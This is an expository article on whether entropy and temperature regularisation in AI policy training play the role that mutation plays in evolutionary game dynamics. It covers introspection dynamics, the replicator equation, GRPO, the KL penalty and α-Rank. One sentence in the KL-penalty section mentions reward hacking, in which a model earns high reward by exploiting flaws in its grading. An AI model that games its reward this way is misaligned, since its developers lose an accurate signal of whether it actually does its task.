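# Strong selection, mutation and entropy: does entropy or temperature regularisation stabilise AI policy training as mutation stabilises evolution?

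## Background: selection strength, mutation and how AI policies are trained

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when behaviours with higher payoffs spread at the expense of those with lower payoffs. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a program changes its behaviour when some of its outputs earn more reward than others. The mathematics of the two fields overlaps a good deal, and both have to account for noise, such as when individuals copy the worse strategy, genes mutate, or programs try actions that look inferior. Two quantities describe most of the noise in evolutionary models. Selection strength, usually written β, measures how sharply a learner responds to payoff differences. The mutation rate, μ, is the fixed probability of a random change in behaviour, whatever the payoffs. In AI training, researchers describe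 noise mainly in terms of temperature and entropy, and they disagree about whether any of it has the same effect as mutation.

### A learner as a random process

The simplest case has one player, two actions and no opponent. Action A pays 1 and action B pays 0. At each step the player looks at what the other action would pay and switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · gain)),

where the gain is the other action's payoff minus the current one. This is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function of the same shape in statistical physics. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, use it for players who weigh their own action against their own alternative, a model with the name introspection dynamics, and they describe its two extremes. Near β = 0 the player tosses a coin. For large β the probability becomes a step function, and the player always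 moves to the better action.

From B the gain is +1 and from A it is −1, so the rule gives:

| β | Chance of switching from B to A | Chance of switching from A to B | Long-run share of time on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.0000002% | 99.9999998% |

At β = 20 the player leaves A about once in 485 million steps. Whether 20 is a large value depends on the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

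*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) uses the current action's advantage as the input to the Fermi function, so its formula has no minus sign, but the probabilities are the same. The paper also adds mutation, so that at each step the player takes a random action with some small probability, regardless of payoffs, and otherwise uses the Fermi comparison.

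The last column of the table is the stationary distribution, the share of time a random process spends in each state in the long run. With two states, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A over a long run, so the time share of A multiplied by the chance of leaving A equals the time share of B multiplied by the chance of leaving B. MIT's lecture notes *Markov Chains II* (2018) also give each share as one divided by the average number of steps between visits to that state. A share of about two in a billion for B therefore means an average of one visit every 485 million steps.

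A process with finitely many states has only one stationary distribution if it can get from every state to every other, in one step or in several. Berkeley's course notes, CS 70's *Discrete Mathematics and Probability Theory* (2025), illustrate this with two states and a probability *a* of switching between them. Any *a* above zero connects the states. At *a* = 0 both states are absorbing, so the process never leaves the one it starts in. Each state then has a stationary distribution with all the probability on that state, and every weighted average of the two is also stationary, according to the MIT notes. The long-run distribution therefore depends on where the process starts.

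If every state can be reached from every other, the stationary distribution is unique, but this condition isn't necessary. If A is absorbing and B leads to A, the stationary distribution is still unique and puts all its weight on A, so a learner can have a unique long run and still be stuck in one state. A process with a unique stationary distribution also may not converge to it. With *a* = 1, the CS 70 example switches states at every step, so it spends half its time in each, but the probability of finding it in a given state keeps alternating between 0 and 1. The Fermi rule at finite β avoids both problems because all its switching probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

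### From one learner to a population

In a population, payoffs take effect through reproduction or copying. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) reviews the standard models. In one of them, pairwise comparison, an individual meets a randomly drawn role model and copies its strategy with the Fermi probability, where the gain is now the role model's payoff minus the individual's own. Copying is an imitative rule, which means it can only increase actions already in use, so a strategy that dies out never comes back. An innovative rule can adopt an action that nobody is using. Traulsen and Hauert's example is a player who picks the best reply to the current population, whether or not anyone plays that reply. The lone player with actions A and B is innovative in the same sense.

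Under imitation without mutation, a finite population of two types, A and B, has two absorbing states, all A and all B. Takeover by one type is called fixation, and it can happen without a payoff advantage. If both types earn the same payoff, a single newcomer in a population of N takes over by chance with probability 1/N.

In a very large population the luck averages out, and an ordinary differential equation, the replicator equation, describes what remains:

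dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

Here x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its payoff (or fitness) and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Because of the factor x_i, a share of zero stays at zero, however high the type's payoff would be. This is called the imitative property.

Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, add a mutation term. When mutants spread evenly over all n types, the equation becomes

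dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + μ (1/n − x_i).

The new term pulls every share towards 1/n. For an absent type it equals μ/n, which is positive, so the type reappears. Bauer and colleagues allow mutants to be distributed across the types in any fixed proportions, and the even spread is the special case that matters most here. They derive the equation by letting selection and mutation weaken at the same rate, so μ is the speed of mutation relative to selection and no longer a probability per step. If A has a payoff of 1, B has a payoff of 0 and μ is 0.01, the population settles at about 99.5% A and 0.5% B.

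The uniqueness result for random processes does not carry over to this equation. Take a coordination game in which each type earns 1 from meeting its own kind and 0 from meeting the other, so each type's payoff equals its share of the population. Without mutation, the population ends up all A or all B, depending on which was ahead at the start. With μ = 0.02, it still ends at one of two resting points, about 99% A or about 99% B. The even mix becomes the only resting point once μ reaches 0.5, which fits the general result of Bauer and colleagues, who prove uniqueness under very high mutation. In a finite population with random mutation, by contrast, any μ above zero connects all the states, and the stationary distribution is unique, though the population may spend a very long time near one end before it crosses to the other.

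### How an AI policy learns

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an AI system chooses its actions or outputs. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible text answer to a question. The neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Softmax probabilities can be extremely close to zero but never exactly zero.

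The reward is a score given to an output. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained to reason through problems, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used rules to compute one part of the reward from whether the final answer was correct and another from whether the text followed the required format. Policy-gradient training samples outputs from the policy, compares each reward with a baseline, and adjusts the network's parameters to make outputs with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. An output's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, sometimes rescaled.

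Policy gradient training already resembles evolution. Suppose the policy covers a short list of answers with one logit each. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, write the average update to the logit of answer i as p_i (R_i − R̄), the answer's probability multiplied by its reward advantage over the policy's average. The factor p_i makes the logits of rare answers change slowly. A variant, natural policy gradient, removes this factor, and the probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly, with reward in place of fitness. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation of the same family for GRPO and liken that method to natural selection.

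GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and remains in use. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO does without it:

1. Draw a group of answers to the same question.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the advantage in a policy-gradient step, with a limit on how far one step can move the policy.

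DeepSeek-AI drew 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even when, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, most of the answers were wrong.

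A policy's entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out the policy is. Entropy is highest, at ln n, when all n options are equally likely, and zero when one option has all the probability. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2025), entropy often falls steadily during GRPO training. The end point of this fall is collapse, where the policy concentrates on one or very few answers.

### Five kinds of noise in training

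Five methods keep some randomness in a learner's choices, and papers often conflate them. Two change the training objective, and three change how the learner picks an action or output.

| Device | What it changes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax temperature τ | The step from action scores to choices | Probability proportional to exp(Q_i/τ) |
| Entropy bonus | The objective | Expected reward + τ · H |
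| Sampling temperature T | The drawing of outputs during training | Draws proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is a logit |
| KL penalty | The objective | Expected reward − λ · divergence from a reference policy |
| ε-greedy choice | The choice of action | Best-scoring action with probability 1 − ε + ε/n, each other action with ε/n |

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2018) studies softmax temperature in its original setting. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of the reward from each action, and chooses an action by applying softmax to these estimates divided by the temperature τ. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate as τ approaches zero, and chooses every action with equal probability as τ grows without limit. With two actions, the formula reduces to the Fermi function, with β = 1/τ and the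 difference between the two estimates as the gain.

An entropy bonus instead makes a spread-out policy worth more. With payoffs of 1 and 0 again and τ = 0.5, a policy that always plays A scores 1 on the objective. An even mix scores 0.85, made up of 0.5 for reward and 0.35 for entropy. A policy that plays A 88.1% of the time gets the best score, about 1.06, and 88.1% is also the figure for β = 2 in the Fermi table. The figures match because, as Kianercy and Galstyan show, Q-learning with fixed rewards and softmax temperature τ settles on the policy that maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy. This agreement depends on the scores being estimates of payoffs. The logits in policy-gradient training are not payoff estimates and have no natural ceiling, so they can keep drifting apart for as long as one answer earns more than the rest. Dividing them by a constant does not stop the drift.

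Sampling temperature has the same formula as softmax temperature, but it applies only while the model is generating text to learn from. To avoid confusing the two, *SCOPE-RL* uses separate symbols for the standard policy and its temperature-scaled variant. DeepSeek-AI sampled outputs at temperature 1 in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1 and at 0.7 in the second, where higher values led to incoherent text. Sampling temperature affects which answers appear in a group, but it does not increase the reward of a spread-out policy.

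The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_i / p_i of the reference) over the policy's own outputs. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) writes the objective in the usual form, as reward minus a weight times this divergence. Papers tend to call the weight β, which is confusing here because a larger weight restrains the policy's change, whereas a larger selection strength increases it. The penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point and so prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some recent projects leave the penalty out.

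If the reference policy were perfectly even, the divergence would equal ln n − H, and the penalty would be an entropy bonus apart from a constant. In practice the reference is an earlier version of the model, which strongly favours some outputs, so the penalty pulls the policy towards that version's probabilities rather than towards evenness. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty weight of 0.04. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the newest policy every 400 steps. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the traditional method subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO usually adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

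ε-greedy choice is the plainest of the five. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest score. For two actions and ε = 0.1 the worse action keeps a 5% share whether it pays 1 less or 10 less. Under softmax with τ = 0.5 the same change in payoffs cuts its share from 12% to about two in a billion. Of all these devices, ε-greedy choice is the closest in form to mutation, since its random picks come at a fixed rate whatever the payoffs.

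### The question and three views

One view is that an entropy term in AI policy training acts as mutation does in evolution. Bauer and colleagues give this some support by remarking that Q-learning modifies the replicator equation by a term that can be read as mutation-like. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) suggests a rival view, because it uses the inverse of temperature to control the intensity of selection. On this view, temperature sets selection strength, and an entropy bonus changes the objective. Hwang and Hwang hold that the effect of any such term depends on where it enters the training update.

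## What breaks when selection is infinitely strong, and what mutation repairs

When payoffs alone decide every move, a model of learning can come to a halt. Evolutionary game theorists use mutation partly to prevent this. To judge whether an entropy term does the same thing, we need to know what mutation does, which varies with the game and the learning rule. In some games infinitely strong selection causes no problems, and some learning rules need mutation even when selection is weak.

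### Introspection dynamics

The lone player who compares action A with action B is using the simplest form of introspection dynamics. *Introspection dynamics* (Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe, 2022) proposed the rule for games whose players may differ in their options and payoffs. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares their current action with a random alternative, assuming that nobody else changes.

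Copying works less well when players differ. If a rich player gives to a common fund at little cost to itself, a poor player who copies the gift may lose by doing so. Introspection avoids this because each player considers only its own payoffs. With two players who can each cooperate (C) or defect (D), the process moves among the states CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is player 1's action.

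### An exact formula for additive games

Foster and colleagues solve the model exactly for additive games, in which a player's gain from changing its action is the same whatever the others do. In the donation game, for example, a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b, so a player gains c by switching to defection whether or not its partner cooperates.

When a player's turn comes, it mutates to cooperation with probability μ0, mutates to defection with probability μ1, and makes the comparison with the remaining probability, 1 − μ0 − μ1. A defector who makes the comparison switches to cooperation with probability φ(δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(βδ)), where δ is the payoff advantage of defecting over cooperating, which is c in this game.

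Suppose a defector gets its turn. It ends up cooperating through mutation with probability μ0, or through the comparison with probability (1 − μ0 − μ1) φ(δ). Now suppose that the player was cooperating. Mutation leaves it cooperating with probability μ0. The comparison makes it defect with probability φ(−δ), which equals 1 − φ(δ), and so leaves it cooperating with probability φ(δ). The total is the same in both cases:

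p = φ(δ)(1 − μ0 − μ1) + μ0.

The player's next action doesn't depend on its current one, so p is also the long-run share of time it spends cooperating. Because the game is additive, the next action doesn't depend on the other player's action either. The players' actions are therefore independent in the long run, and the share of time spent in each joint state is the product of the individual shares.

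Foster and colleagues work through a case with b = 1, costs of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2, β = 5, μ0 = 0.05 and μ1 = 0.15. Without mutation, player 1 would cooperate 4.7% of the time and player 2 37.8%. Mutation moves both rates towards 25%, to 8.8% and 35.2%, because a quarter of all mutations lead to cooperation. Multiplying the two players' rates of cooperation and defection gives 59.1% for DD, 32.1% for DC, 5.7% for CD and 3.1% for CC.

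The same formula gives the share of time each player cooperates at other selection strengths:

| β | Player 1, no mutation | Player 1, with mutation | Player 2, no mutation | Player 2, with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 8.8% | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 5.0% | 0.005% | 5.0% |
| Infinite | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |

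With mutation, cooperation stops falling at μ0. If cooperation had a higher payoff than defection, it would rise only as far as 1 − μ1, or 85%. At infinite β, only the sign of the payoff difference matters, so both players cooperate exactly 5% of the time, even though player 1 loses six times as much payoff by cooperating as player 2 does.

Mutation can also make the action with the lower payoff more common. With μ0 = 0.25 and μ1 = 0.05, player 2 would cooperate 51% of the time at β = 5, although defecting always gives it a higher payoff. This requires unequal mutation rates, because equal rates move each share closer to one half but never past it.

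### A frozen state and a choice of frozen states

Foster and colleagues write that without mutation, the process "degenerates" in the limit of infinitely strong selection. Finite β is sufficient for a unique stationary distribution, as Couto and colleagues state, but it isn't necessary. Foster and colleagues remark that uniqueness "requires finite β", but their own donation game is a counterexample. At infinite β without mutation, a cooperator defects as soon as its turn comes, and a defector never changes. Every starting point leads to DD, where the process stays, so the stationary distribution is unique, with all its probability on DD.

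The stag hunt is a game where uniqueness does fail. Its name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. In the version that Foster and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player b − c, a lone cooperator loses c, and a defector gets 0. With b = 1 and c = 0.6 for both players, one player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
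|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating is better by 0.4 if the other player cooperates and worse by 0.6 if the other defects. The game is therefore not additive, and the formula for p does not apply. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict Nash equilibria, meaning each player would lose by changing its action alone.

Couto and colleagues note that strict Nash equilibria correspond to absorbing states in the limit of infinite β. A pair that starts at CC or DD stays there. A pair that starts at CD or DC has a 50% chance of reaching each equilibrium, depending on which player moves next. Because there are two absorbing states, the stationary distribution is not unique, and the long run depends on where the pair starts.

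At finite β, the stag hunt has one stationary distribution. When both players have the same β, a formula from Couto and colleagues gives CC, CD, DC and DD weights in the proportions exp(0.4β) : 1 : 1 : exp(0.6β) for these payoffs. At β = 5, the pair spends 25.1% of its time at CC, 68.1% at DD and 3.4% in each mixed state.

This uniqueness can matter very little in practice. At β = 100, the pair needs about 2 × 10^17 steps on average to leave CC, which would take more than seven years at a billion steps a second. Leaving DD would take more than three billion years at the same rate. Over any period an experimenter could observe, where the pair is depends on where it started, just as it does at infinite β.

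A process can keep moving even when β is infinite. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so in every state exactly one player would gain by switching. Under introspection at infinite β, the players cycle through all four states forever and spend a quarter of their time in each.

| Game | Behaviour at infinite β without mutation | Stationary distributions | What mutation adds |
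|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | Always ends at DD | One, with no spread | Spread |
| Stag hunt | Ends at CC or DD | Infinitely many | Uniqueness and spread |
| Matching pennies | Goes round all four states | One, evenly spread | Nothing essential |

In the stag hunt, a small amount of mutation is enough to move the pair between the two equilibria. With infinite β and μ0 = μ1 = 0.01, the pair switches about once every 200 steps and spends 49.5% of its time at each equilibrium, whereas the Fermi noise favoured DD.

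It is less obvious that the donation game needed repair. Under introspection, if the payoffs changed so that cooperation earned more than defection, each player in a pair frozen at DD would switch at its next turn, even without mutation or any other noise. The players stay at DD only because defection is still the best choice for each of them individually.

### Copying and trying out

If everyone in a population that learns by copying defects, and the payoffs then change to favour cooperation, the population can remain trapped in defection because there is no cooperator to copy. Introspective players are not trapped in this way.

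Noisier copying does not stop the population from becoming uniform. Suppose there are ten players, five of each type, and β = 0. At each step, a random player looks at another and copies it with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. The population becomes uniform after about 116 steps on average, and copying changes nothing from then on. Higher values of β affect which type takes over and how long it takes, but uniform populations are absorbing at every β.

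An imitative rule therefore needs mutation at every selection strength for its long-run behaviour not to depend on where it started, while an innovative rule such as introspection needs none as long as β is finite. It matters whether an AI policy that learns from its own sampled answers resembles a copier or an introspective player, because raising the temperature (lowering β) keeps an introspective player switching strategies but leaves a uniform population of copiers uniform.

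Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, similarly distinguish "extrinsic" rules, under which players look at one another's payoffs, from "intrinsic" rules, under which each player looks only at its own. Their extrinsic examples are Fermi imitation and the Moran process, in which a random player copies another's action and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. They report long-run shares for both only when μ is above zero. Their intrinsic examples are introspection dynamics and aspiration dynamics, the latter of which has each player compare its payoff with a target. They describe both as ergodic for every μ, including zero, meaning that the process can reach every state and has a unique long-run distribution. This also requires β to be finite. At infinite β, a pair of players using introspection stops at a strict equilibrium, and players using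 aspiration dynamics never change their actions once they all earn more than their targets.

### From millions of states to a few

Mutation gives a copying population a unique long-run distribution over its possible states, but computing that distribution can be hard. In an example from Veller and Hayward (2018), *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, two populations of 20, each with four strategies, together have about three million possible states. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, show that if mutation is rare, it is enough to consider the states in which everyone plays the same strategy. Veller and Hayward extend this result to several populations, where it is enough to consider the states in which everyone within each population plays the same strategy. This leaves 16 states in their example.

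For a single population the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Everyone plays strategy i.
2. After a long wait, one player mutates to strategy j. Let m_ij be the relative rate at which this happens.
3. Before anyone else mutates, the new type either dies out or takes over. Let ρ_ij be its probability of taking over.
4. The population therefore moves from "all i" to "all j" at a rate proportional to m_ij × ρ_ij.

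These rates define a small random process with one state for each strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that, as the mutation rate goes to zero, the stationary distribution of the full process approaches that of the small process. The time spent in mixed populations shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate. The theorem assumes that, without mutation, an absent strategy stays absent and every mixed population eventually becomes uniform. It also assumes that two mutants almost never arise together and that the small process has only one stationary distribution.

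With two types and equal mutation rates, the share of time the population plays A is the probability that a single A takes over a population of B, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the reverse takeover. Suppose A has a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0, and the ten members of the population copy each other by the Fermi rule with β = 0.5. A single A then takes over a population of B with probability 0.396, and a single B takes over a population of A with probability 0.0044. The population therefore plays A 0.396 / (0.396 + 0.0044) = 98.9% of the time.

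Mutation makes the share well defined, but the mutation rate does not appear in this result. The payoffs, β and the population size determine how large the share is. A lone introspective player with β = 0.5 would spend only 62% of its time on A and would need β = 4.5 to reach 98.9%. The population multiplies the selection strength by its size minus one, because an inferior type must win many unlikely steps in a row to take over.

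Even with mutation, copiers don't behave like introspective players. Suppose five players can each put 2 units into a pool, which is multiplied by 7 and shared equally among them. Each player gets back 2.8 units from their own contribution of 2, so they do better by contributing. But in any mixed group, the players who contribute nothing earn 2 units more than those who contribute. At β = 0.5, introspective players without mutation contribute 60% of the time. Copiers with rare mutation contribute only 1.8% of the time, because they tend to copy the higher earners, who contributed nothing. *The Cooperation Ceiling* gives a general upper bound on cooperation under extrinsic rules, which intrinsic rules can exceed.

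Equal mutation rates cancel, but unequal ones do not. If B players in the two-type example mutate a tenth as often as A players, A's share drops from 98.9% to 90%. Fudenberg and Imhof give a more striking case with three strategies, each of which is a strict equilibrium. When everyone plays the same strategy, the payoffs are 1, 2.5 and 4. Their population follows the Moran process, and they compare equal mutation rates with a case in which players of strategy 2 mutate a hundred times less often than the others:

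| Population size | Mutation rates | Strategy 1 (pays 1) | Strategy 2 (pays 2.5) | Strategy 3 (pays 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 10 | Strategy 2 mutates less | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Equal | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 50 | Strategy 2 mutates less | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

In the small population, which strategy dominates depends more on the pattern of mutation than on the payoffs. Each of the four rows has a single long-run outcome, but that outcome differs from row to row.

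### How rare mutation has to be

The reduction to uniform populations works only if mutation is rare enough for each mutant type to die out or take over before the next one appears.

*Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) analyses very weak selection in a large population of size N. If the mutation rate μ is far below 1/N, the population is nearly always uniform, and a strategy's rank depends on how well it does in takeovers against each rival separately. If μ is far above 1/N, all the strategies are always present, and the ones that do best against an even mix are the most common. In between, a strategy exceeds its equal share when the sum of two terms, one for each regime, is positive, with the high-mutation term multiplied by Nμ.

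The two regimes can rank the same strategies differently. With Fudenberg and Imhof's payoffs and very weak selection, strategy 2 is more common than strategy 1 when Nμ, the population size times the mutation rate, is below 2, and less common when it is above 2. In a population of 1,000, the order reverses at a mutation rate of 0.2%.

With stronger selection, how low the mutation rate must be depends on the game. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2012) compares the true stationary distribution with the approximate one and finds that for most two-strategy games a rate below 1/(N ln N) is low enough, which is about 0.2% for a population of 100. The exception is a coexistence game, where the best reply to each strategy is the other one. Either type then does better when it is rare, so a mutant's descendants can persist alongside the old type for a very long time.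 The rate must therefore be below exp(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10^−45 for the same population. Mutations that rare would practically never occur in a real process, so the small chain is of little use for coexistence games except in small populations.

Infinite β causes a separate difficulty. Veller and Hayward restrict their version of the theorem to finitely strong selection, under which even a poor strategy has some chance of spreading. If ten copiers play the stag hunt at infinite β, a single cooperator among defectors earns less than everyone else and disappears, as does a single defector among cooperators. One mutation is therefore never enough to turn one uniform population into the other, and the small chain again has two absorbing states. The full process still has a unique stationary distribution for any μ above zero, but it can move between the uniform populations only when several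 mutants are present at once.

### Ranking AI agents with α-Rank

The same problem arises in a method for evaluating AI systems. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank AI agents by imagining that they evolve. The input is a table of how well the agents do against one another, for instance the win rates of several versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Each seat in the game has its own population of m individuals, and at almost every moment each population consists of copies of a single agent. Occasionally a mutant appears in one population. If its payoff exceeds that of the resident agent by Δ, it takes over with probability

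(1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. This is the expression behind the 39.6% in the two-type example, with α in place of β. The share of time that the process spends on each combination of agents is that combination's score.

α-Rank can handle cycles, unlike the Elo ratings used in chess. In rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the third, it gives each option a score of one third. Omidshafiei and colleagues apply α-Rank to AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, simulated football players and poker.

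For any finite α, the process can reach every combination of agents, so the ranking is unique. But the method is meant to use a very large α, so that the scores reflect which agent does better against which and depend little on worse agents taking over by chance. At infinite α, a worse agent never takes over, and the process ends up in a combination, or a cycle of combinations, that no player gains by leaving. The ranking is still unique if there is only one such end point, but if there are several, as in the stag hunt, it depends on where the process starts.

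Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore look for a value of α that is large but not too large. They start with a small value and raise it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. On a computer, rounding can break the chain even when α is finite. With the stag-hunt payoffs, m = 50 and α = 40, the probability of leaving mutual cooperation is about 10^−340. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed chain can never leave mutual cooperation.

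In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) describe an alternative that sets α to infinity and then adds a small perturbation to every possible move between neighbouring combinations. Every combination can again be reached from every other, so the ranking is unique. This version also needs less data, because it uses only the order of the payoffs, not their size. Suppose two players each choose among four agents, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the relevant payoffs always differ by at least 0.1. By the bound Rowland and colleagues prove, about 5,200 games for each of the 16 combinations are enough to get every comparison right with 90% confidence. Their bound for finite α, by contrast, grows exponentially with α.

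The added perturbation is mutation in the strict sense if it has the same size on every move, because it then does not depend on payoffs. A large finite α leaves a little noise that depends on payoffs. Both give a unique ranking, but the rankings can differ. In the stag hunt, a large finite α puts nearly all the weight on mutual defection, while equal perturbations split the weight evenly between the two equilibria.

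## The view that entropy regularisation is mutation

Many researchers use "mutation" for any term that keeps a learning agent's policy spread out, whether or not the term's size depends on payoffs. The usage goes back to *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (2003), in which Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts compared a Q-learning agent's exploration with mutation in a population. They calculated that an agent's policy follows the replicator equation plus one extra term when the agent learns by Q-learning, chooses actions by softmax and takes very small steps. An entropy bonus can produce the same extra term.

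### Deriving the extra term

The derivation that Kianercy and Galstyan give runs as follows, with α as the learning rate (not the α of α-Rank):

1. The agent takes action i, receives a reward r_i, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it: Q_i ← Q_i + α(r_i − Q_i).
2. If the agent updates all its estimates in many tiny steps, each one changes at the rate dQ_i/dt = α(r_i − Q_i).
3. The agent chooses action i with the softmax probability x_i, proportional to exp(Q_i/τ). When the estimates change, so does this probability: dx_i/dt = (x_i/τ)(dQ_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dQ_j/dt).
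4. Putting step 2 into step 3 gives dx_i/dt = (αx_i/τ)[(r_i − r̄) − (Q_i − Q̄)], where r̄ and Q̄ are averages over the agent's own policy.
5. Softmax also works in reverse. Each Q_i equals τ ln x_i plus a constant that is the same for every action, so Q_i − Q̄ equals τ(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j).

The estimates then drop out, and the result contains only probabilities and rewards:

dx_i/dt = αx_i [(r_i − r̄)/τ − (ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)].

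The first part of the bracket is the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness and 1/τ as the selection strength. The second part compares the logarithm of an action's probability with the average logarithm. It moves probability from common actions to rare ones.

Suppose again that A has a payoff of 1, B has a payoff of 0 and τ = 0.5, and that α = 1. When A and B have equal shares, the second part is zero and A's share grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. When A's share is 95%, the first part contributes 0.095 to its growth rate and the second subtracts 0.140, so A's share falls. The two parts cancel when A's share is 88.1%, which is the softmax share for these payoffs.

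An entropy bonus leads to the same equation if the agent learns by natural policy gradient. The bonus changes the marginal value of action i from r_i to r_i − τ ln x_i, apart from a constant. With that value in place of fitness, the replicator equation becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i [(r_i − r̄) − τ(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)].

Here τ multiplies the second part, whereas in the Q-learning equation it divides the first. This only changes the unit of time, so the policy settles in the same place. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) derives this equation in two ways and relates it to experience-weighted attraction, a learning scheme whose "attractions" serve the same purpose as Q-values.

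### How the term got its name

The link between the two fields began with selection alone. In 1997 Börgers and Sarin proved that a very simple learner follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) retraces the argument. The learner takes an action, earns a reward r between 0 and 1, raises that action's probability by r times its distance from 1, and lowers the other probabilities in proportion. Let x_i be the probability of action i, r_i its average reward, and r̄ the average reward over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. On average, action i gains x_i(1 − x_i)r_i when the learner uses it and loses x_i x_j r_j to each other action j. The total is x_i(r_i − r̄), which is the replicator equation's selection term, with no mutation term.

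The equation for Q-learning does contain more than selection, and Tuyls and colleagues matched exploitation in machine learning with selection in evolution, and exploration with mutation. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, and Tuyls and Nowé (2005), in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reason that evolution combines selection with mutation and that the first part of the equation is exactly the replicator's selection, so they treat the rest as mutation. They add that mutation raises entropy, and that mutation and exploration both "take care of providing variety".

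't Hoen and Tuyls also put the equation to practical use, in a study of two agents that do best when they choose different tasks. At a low selection strength, the equation predicted that each agent would keep mixing its tasks in a ratio of about 83 to 17. At five times that strength, it predicted that the agents would divide the tasks between them, and simulated Q-learners did so.

Neither reason singles out mutation, however. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, had already derived the same equation and explained the second part as forgetting. Their agents add up past rewards in a memory that fades at a rate α, and choose by softmax with a separate sensitivity β:

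dx_i/dt = x_i [β(r_i − r̄) − α(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)].

If memory is perfect, α is zero and the second part vanishes, whatever the value of β. The agent still chooses at random by softmax at every step, but its policy follows the plain replicator equation. The second part therefore comes from the "−Q_i" in the Q-learning update, which makes the agent discard a fraction of its old estimate each time it learns, and random choice alone is not enough to produce it. Tuyls and colleagues interpreted this part as exploration, but the algebra supports interpreting it as forgetting at least as strongly.

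The derivation also assumes that the agent updates every estimate at every step, whereas a real Q-learner updates only the action it just took. To correct for this, Kaisers and Tuyls introduced frequency-adjusted Q-learning in 2010. It divides the size of each update by the action's probability, so an action taken 1% of the time gets updates 100 times larger. Bloembergen and colleagues report that this version follows the equation precisely.

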